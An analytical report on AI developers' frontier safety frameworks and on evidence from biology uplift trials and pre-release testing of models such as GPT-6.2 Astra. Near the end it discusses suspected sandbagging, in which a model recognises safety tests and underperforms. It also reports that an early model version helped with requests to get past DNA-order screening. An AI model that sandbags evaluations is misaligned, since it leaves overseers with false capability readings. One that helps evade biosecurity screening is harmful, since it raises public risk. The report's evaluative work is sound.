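The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. ASL-3 combines a security standard against theft of the model with a deployment standard against misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports that during the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and it lengthened the interval between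 tests from three months to six. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The deployment standard is mainly meant to prevent people with relatively modest resources and expertise from obtaining chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

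Anthropic later explained that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when some models had clearly approached a threshold but had not clearly passed it. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

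In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company can weaken an if-then commitment by relaxing the required safeguards as well as by raising the threshold.

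Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

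Anthropic's weapons thresholds are CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. They correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised CB-2 so that it would "better track the threat model of concern", meaning the route to harm that worries the company. Unlike Anthropic's earlier CBRN thresholds, neither covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

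Anthropic's published account of the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, up to version 3.3, mentions thresholds for weapons and for the automation of AI research, but none for cyber capabilities. The company does test how well its models can carry out cyberattacks, as later results for Claude Mythos Preview show, but a strong result does not have the same formal meaning as a High or Critical rating at OpenAI.

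Google DeepMind has a similar system, the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework, sharpening the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level. It combines early-warning tests with a wider analysis of the model, and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

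### Four hypothetical models

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular cases.

| What the model can do | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help a novice make a known biological weapon | High | CB-1 |
| Help experts create a new biological weapon | Critical if the weapon is highly dangerous, otherwise no threshold | CB-2 |
| Attack hardened computer systems unaided | High or Critical | No cyber threshold |
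| Guide an armed drone | No threshold | No threshold |

A model that helps a novice is rated High only if the novice could not have made the weapon without it. If a biology graduate could have made the weapon with the tools available in 2021 and the model merely saves a few weeks, the model has not enabled that person to make it, although it may enable others with less skill.

A model that attacks computer systems is rated High if it automates familiar methods against reasonably hardened targets. It is rated Critical if a user gives it only a goal and it devises a new strategy and carries it out against a hardened target. The definitions do not specify the boundary between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", so two careful evaluators could rate the same model differently.

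A model that guides an armed drone does not meet any of OpenAI's definitions, because steering a weapon and choosing its targets is not a biological, chemical or cyber capability, or a form of AI self-improvement. It also falls outside two research categories that sound relevant. "Long-range autonomy" means carrying out, without human direction, a threat that already counts as High, such as a cyberattack. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers models that survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown. A model that hacked into a military drone might well count, however, because OpenAI gives the hacking of military systems as one reason for its Critical cyber threshold.

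The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to covering the drone. Its "loss of control" category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. But the category is about models that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down, so it could cover a drone that attacks people against its operator's wishes but would not cover one that works as its operator intends.

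OpenAI gives no reason for leaving weapon systems out of its categories, but its five criteria suggest some possible ones. A single drone with ordinary explosives will not kill thousands of people, so it does not meet the severity criterion, although a large fleet might. Weapons that select their own targets existed before 2021, which makes it harder to call the harm net new, unless general-purpose models make such weapons much cheaper or available to new groups. A company could in good faith decide either point differently. In practice, usage rules and contracts govern military uses of this kind.

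Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research do not fit the drone either.

### Disputes about the thresholds

Some critics find the thresholds too high. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), welcomed the Beta but thought its critical levels seemed too high, because "if you get this wrong all could be lost". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, says that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity also seems too high and that the High threshold is vague. It adds that the High threshold requires a model to automate attacks, whereas models might make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything.

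The Beta's medium level did cover large gains in attackers' productivity. But a medium rating never blocked a release, so OpenAI lost an early warning rather than a safeguard when it removed the level. OpenAI also applies its thresholds more strictly than their wording suggests. It begins work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it has treated some models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out. Neither practice addresses harm from a model that is clearly below the threshold, which is the concern behind the objection about human attackers.

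According to the same commentary, misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity is relatively low-stakes as long as the company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, where small attacks are common, than for biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could cause a pandemic. It also does not apply to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

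Mowshowitz also objected to the removal of persuasion. OpenAI had argued in version 2 that persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm, and that the company handles the risk through usage rules, monitoring and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but denied that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". The removal is somewhat relevant to cyberattacks because the Beta's persuasion category included tests of social engineering.

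Another disputed change in version 2 lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This comparison somewhat overstates the change. The Beta's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if it judged the safeguards good enough. But the Beta had no exception for rivals' actions.

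OpenAI set conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to a rival, to avoid what it called "a race to the bottom on safety". It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might forbid this, but OpenAI could argue that people who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI is right, though, that strict safeguards at one company achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere with weak ones.

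In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its own safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the risks called for joint action. Politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

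It is better to admit that a safeguard is out of reach than to redefine it until it is easy. But this is a weaker argument for dropping the pledge to pause, because a company can pause alone. The difficulty is that less careful competitors might carry on, and Anthropic would then lose its position without making the world much safer. The strength of that argument depends on how much more careful Anthropic is, which outsiders can only partly check. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion.

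OpenAI's version 2 still requires the company to halt development at Critical, but only until it has specified safeguards that it considers adequate.

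## Trials of whether models help novices with biology

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on how much a model helps people with little training make a known biological weapon. Asking volunteers to make one would be unethical, so researchers give novices harmless tasks that need similar skills and compare those who have a model with those who don't. In the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, people with models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks, but in a study of biology problems solved at a computer, those with models did far better.

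### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, people who were already more capable might choose the one with models, and researchers couldn't separate their skill from the model's help. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups but may not in small ones.

The control group gets the internet without AI, because uplift is the improvement over the tools people would otherwise have. Researchers now have to enforce this, since ordinary search engines also show answers written by AI. Graders should not know which group the work came from (blind grading). Researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. Paskov, Wei and colleagues discuss the methodological problems of these trials, which they call human uplift studies,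 in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

Replacing a dangerous task with a harmless one makes a trial safe but limits what researchers can learn from it. A person who produces a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory has some relevant skill, but has not had to obtain a dangerous pathogen, find somewhere to work or avoid attention.

### Earlier studies and the Virology Capabilities Test

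In the first studies, people researched or planned a biological attack on paper, with or without a model. OpenAI and RAND each published one in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for those who had a model. Anthropic later ran planning trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The novices did notably better with the models, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that trials of this kind had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. With groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result.

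The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is a written test about practical laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, wrote its 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on this test. About three dozen leading experts who answered parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

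The experts' score looks poor partly because the marking is strict. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

Once models outscored experts on such tests, companies could no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety. They needed to know whether a novice could use the models' answers to do the laboratory work.

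### The laboratory trial of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models help novices with laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

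The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, spread over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. They knew what they had to produce but had to work out how, and which materials to choose from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up task in measuring tiny amounts of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

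People in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and shuffled them, so the scientists who graded them could not tell which group each came from.

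The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer summary by the same team, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
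| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the stand-in virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

### What nine successes can show

A difference of one person between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues calculate that people with models were 0.79 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's success rate of 6.6% is about right, that interval corresponds to between roughly one and roughly thirteen successes among the 77 people with models. The result is therefore compatible both with models seriously hindering novices and with models more than doubling their chances of success.

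Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. With a baseline that low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model nearly doubled the success rate, to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance if the model raised it to roughly 17%.

The trial is still good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists. Seventy-three of the 77 people with models failed, even though they had weeks of laboratory time, free materials and models without classifiers. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group, or about 21 people, and 12% of the internet group would succeed, so they clearly overestimated what novices could do. They may have been right about the proportional effect of the models,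 though, because the ratio between their two forecasts, 2.25, is inside the confidence interval.

Five people also succeeded without any model or teacher. An attacker doesn't have to be an average novice, and if many people tried, the few who succeeded would matter more than how the typical person did.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which used the effect on each task to help estimate the effect on the others. They estimated that access to models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that models help at all is about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These figures deserve more weight than the comparison of four people with five because they draw on far more of the evidence. But the researchers chose this analysis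 after the trial, and it relies on the tasks being similar enough to pool.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

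The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for that task narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, with 51 successes out of 64 in the model group and 40 out of 64 in the other. However, excluding people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, because those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

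### The computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. None of the problems involved laboratory work. Some were questions with fixed answers, while others required programming or a long written solution. The novices had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

Ten of the participants had no scientific background. They alternated from task to task between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task in a randomly assigned group. The model group could use several leading models and compare their answers.

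After adjusting for differences between participants and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimated that novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and over 17% with them. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was only about three and a half times as high. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

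On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, compared with 22% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' performance relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. The results still show that people without expert training can produce answers of expert quality, at least when someone else has written the question.

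The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given the novices the most relevant scientific paper, so the models had less to add. Zhang and colleagues also report mistakes in running this part of the study, including leaving out a section of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

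On most of the sets, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with models scored about 45% and those without scored about 35%. In a laboratory, acting on a confident wrong answer can waste a week.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. That figure presumably includes people who never met a refusal or didn't think to mention one, so it doesn't show that 89.6% tried something a safeguard should have stopped and succeeded.

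### Why the results differ

The two studies' results are a little closer than their headlines suggest. If accuracy starts at 5%, the lower end of the computer study's odds-ratio interval corresponds to about a 2.4-fold improvement, and the laboratory trial could not rule out a 2.62-fold improvement. Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a fairly precise measurement with a very imprecise one.

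The computer study also required only a correct answer, whereas participants in the laboratory then had to handle liquids and living cells for days, and one mistake could ruin the work. People in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

Test questions also leave out part of the work, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter and describe them to the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why models' good test scores don't translate into equally good results for novices who use them.

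Many participants may not have known how to use the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though photographs could have helped them troubleshoot. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined how much this mattered. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they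 could do entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, in their final attempt, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was about 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the 56 who had requested the right pieces.

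The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the others. Seventeen of the 29 still failed. Even so, the reanalysis shows that a lack of manual skill is unlikely to be the only cause of the poor results, because much of the failure came from the kind of problem that a better model could solve.

### Hands-on skill, materials and organisation

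Some experts think that none of this addresses the main obstacles. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that models are useful for research and planning, but she argues that the later stages require facilities, materials and tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't easily write down. Since every stage has to succeed, help with only a few would not change much. She sees this as a likely reason why experienced teams with institutional support have historically done such work.

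The odds are better for someone who is good at every stage, and the laboratory trial suggests that such people exist. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so completing the core meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in one group and five in the other managed both, whereas about two in each group would have if success at the two tasks had been unrelated.

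The trial also suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge may hinder novices less than expected. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected this to be difficult, yet 55% of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. Harder skills may not be as easy to pick up. Most participants failed to produce even the stand-in, and Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, stresses that getting from genetic material to a working virus is not a simple step.

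The argument about materials and organisation is stronger, or at least the trial does not weaken it. Participants had a working laboratory and supplies, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or finished a complete project alone. The stand-in virus was also easier to produce than influenza, and nobody had to turn it into a weapon.

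One reply is that a lack of motive may explain the rarity of biological attacks as much as their difficulty does. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise. If so, a tool that spreads expertise could matter even if every other obstacle remains. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that a model that gathers and combines information is very different from a search engine, because a novice relying on search would probably fail to find all the pieces.

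Robots may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and corrected errors that the robot's software reported. The robot then assembled DNA successfully in all three attempts. Three runs of one procedure are a small sample, and an attacker would need access to such a robot. But the result suggests that hands-on skill is not a fixed barrier, since programming a robot can replace some of it.

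In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what a much larger effect in a future trial would mean for the real world. They associated a fivefold improvement in the laboratory with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the view that skill is one obstacle among several. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

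### Newer models

The models used in the trial are now old. AI companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks alone, according to a co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026). Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

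That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The evidence for the newer models comes mostly from tests of their answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable on biology tests, but without a distinct jump over earlier models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for DNA work, explicitly warns that it does not measure whether models improve results at the bench. The 2025 trial is a good reason to take such warnings seriously, because the models in it also had excellent test scores.

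The co-author writing for METR proposes repeating laboratory trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to developing a leading biology test. Finding people to run it was harder than paying for it, because the work took a team of four more than a year. The proposal does not suit open-weight models, because it depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help.

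He also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because building good classifiers takes months. Otherwise, if a trial found large uplift, the model would already be in use while the safeguards were unfinished.

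## Biological risk from trained scientists: GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's five cases

A novice can fail at any stage of a biological project, so a model has to help with nearly all of them. A trained scientist may already have a laboratory, suppliers and years of practice, and may need help with only one stage. Suppose that in the earlier made-up project with five stages, a scientist has a 90% chance of success at four stages but only a 10% chance at the fifth, which lies outside their speciality. The project then succeeds about 7% of the time. If a model raises the chance at the fifth stage to 50%, the project succeeds about 33% of the time, five times as often.

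Such people are rare, but there is a likely precedent. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, although he died before any trial.

OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 concern new weapons rather than known ones, so they are more relevant to trained scientists than the lower thresholds are.

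### The tests for High and Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, groups its biological evaluations into tests for High, tests for Critical, and "informational" assessments.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published less than three weeks earlier, gives an idea of what the first two groups contain. It covers a biology version of the older GPT-6 Astra. Four of its tests are about laboratory knowledge: two on correcting procedures that have gone wrong, one on virology troubleshooting and one on biological risk. The other four are closer to research, since the model has to predict biological results, such as how a protein will function. Presumably the first four test for High and the other four for Critical.

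Scores on the knowledge tests depend heavily on how the evaluators count refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 30 and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 56% if the evaluators count refusals as wrong, 80% if they leave them out, and 86% if they count them as correct. The last method gives an upper limit on what the model might know.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it. On the test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point difference therefore reflects a difference in refusals rather than knowledge.

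OpenAI's warning level for High on that test is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, or 85.0% when refusals count as correct. With this adjustment, the model passed the warning level on three of the four tests for High.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better on the tests for Critical. He concludes that, if the results are accurate, there was very little progress between the two models.

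### Tests of research ability

Troubleshooting questions do not show whether a model can help with something new, so OpenAI added several exploratory tests. Turner (2026) describes them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports it. A scientist with a good predictor could skip many experiments that would have failed. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics, who had done the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. Private results matter because a model might remember a published one.

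But 21 results are very few. If a model called 15 of them correctly, or 71%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be no better than chance. The results also come from only seven people, and results from the same laboratory probably resemble each other. Scientists tend to test ideas they already believe in, and if 15 of the 21 hypotheses turned out to be right, a model that always predicted success would also score 71%.

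EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent computational methods for biology. The tasks include predicting what enzymes do, how stable proteins are, and which viruses infect which bacteria. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on data the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. Separate grades are sensible because a novel method may not work, and an accurate one may come straight from a textbook. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for.

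Sequitur Research, a third party, tested in simulation how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results, work that would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance once a run had started. This task is close to the part of the Critical threshold that concerns a model completing the engineering of a threat without human intervention.

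Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur, unlike most of the other testers, found large improvements. A simulation is easier than a real laboratory in one important way, because it contains only the problems its designers thought of. The simulated laboratory was also advanced and well resourced. Few attackers could match it, though a scientist at a major institution might. Each of the older tests for High has a warning level, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be worrying, so a large gain here has no fixed consequence for the model's rating.

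### The search for new threats

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with new biological threats. They used a version without safeguards and worked under strict security. OpenAI published none of the specific findings, because they might draw attention to dangerous ideas. Turner quotes the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It had difficulty combining known concepts into anything creative or new.

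This is only partly reassuring. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for a dangerous idea. But the Critical threshold concerns experts, who may already have an idea and need help carrying it out. A model that is poor at coming up with ideas can still be very good at helping with that work. The exercise shows little about how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform with such an expert.

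OpenAI's rating still seems reasonable on the published evidence. The tests for a Critical rating showed only slight gains, and the experts could not get the model to produce original threats. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but is "not so confident" that it doesn't. He says he would worry more if OpenAI did not already rate the model Critical in cybersecurity, since that rating brings strict safeguards.

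OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that does cross the biological threshold, and is working out four representative scenarios in detail to guide its safeguards. Starting early is a clear improvement, since the company was late with its rules for Critical cyber capabilities.

### SecureBio's independent assessment

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. It tested one version with the full safeguards, one without the classifiers that check requests and answers, and one with neither classifiers nor refusal training.

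| Test | What it measures | GPT-6.2 Astra | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | About 61% | About 3 points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge of human pathogens | Not stated in the summary | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Molecular biology | Not stated in the summary | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Highly specialised knowledge | Not stated in the summary | Lower |
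| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting past the checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 69.8% | 3 points lower (72.8%) |

The scores on the first four tests leave out refused questions. The model also scored about 61% on a newer version of the virology test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It scored far above the typical expert on these knowledge tests.

The differences from GPT-6 Astra are small enough that test conditions could matter. The three-point difference on the Virology Capabilities Test is about ten questions out of 322. Infobae reports that in October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because it had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. That one setting changed the score by 2.4 points, almost as much as the difference between the two generations on the virology test.

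SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. The version without safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task, so its copy was sometimes better than the original. If a developer withholds a biological AI tool but publishes a detailed paper about it, a model that can rebuild the tool makes the withholding less effective, particularly against trained scientists.

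The more important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's test requests for help getting past the checks DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with the classifiers switched off. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that this help could still apply to dangerous sequences.

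SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. In the versions with full safeguards, classifiers had blocked every request, so the public was probably never exposed to this weakness. But someone may find a way around the classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for users it trusts. Those users are likely to be trained scientists, and for them the model's own refusals are the main technical barrier left.

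The correction is good evidence that outside testing before release can work. It is less clear how thorough the correction was, because a perfect result on the test that exposed the problem is weaker evidence than a perfect result on new, similar requests.

### Did the model hold back?

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the biological tests as tests and did worse than it could have, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also sees possible signs of sandbagging in SecureBio's results. He does not claim to know whether any sandbagging was deliberate in any sense.

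The model's progress elsewhere gives the suspicion some support. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the world's best model for scientists. The model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line. It would be a little odd for a model to improve that much at science in general but hardly at all at the biology that safety researchers care about. The gains were large on Sequitur's test, which used harmless organisms and may have looked less like a safety test.

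A simpler explanation, though, is that OpenAI may have made the model better at carrying out work without teaching it much more biology. Terminal-Bench-Science and Sequitur's simulation both require long sequences of actions, while most of the tests that showed no progress consist of separate questions. The scores that fell also did so only slightly, and one would expect small changes in both directions if the two models know about the same amount.

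Researchers could test for sandbagging by disguising the same questions as ordinary coursework. The model's scores should rise if it was sandbagging and stay the same if it had not learned more biology. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the modest scores are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a model that showed no awareness of being tested.

### Specialised design tools

Biologists also use specialized AI models for tasks such as predicting protein shapes or proposing DNA sequences. A well-known example is Evo, which was trained on DNA rather than human language. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These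 viruses do not infect people, and some researchers hope to use similar ones to treat bacterial infections.

Evo can propose a genome that no one has thought of, but it can't explain a laboratory method, notice that an experiment has failed or answer a question in English. The scientists chose the starting point, selected the candidates and did the laboratory work. A specialised tool like this mostly helps experts, because only they can use it well. A general-purpose model can advise on those choices and on the laboratory work, but has usually been worse at designing genomes.

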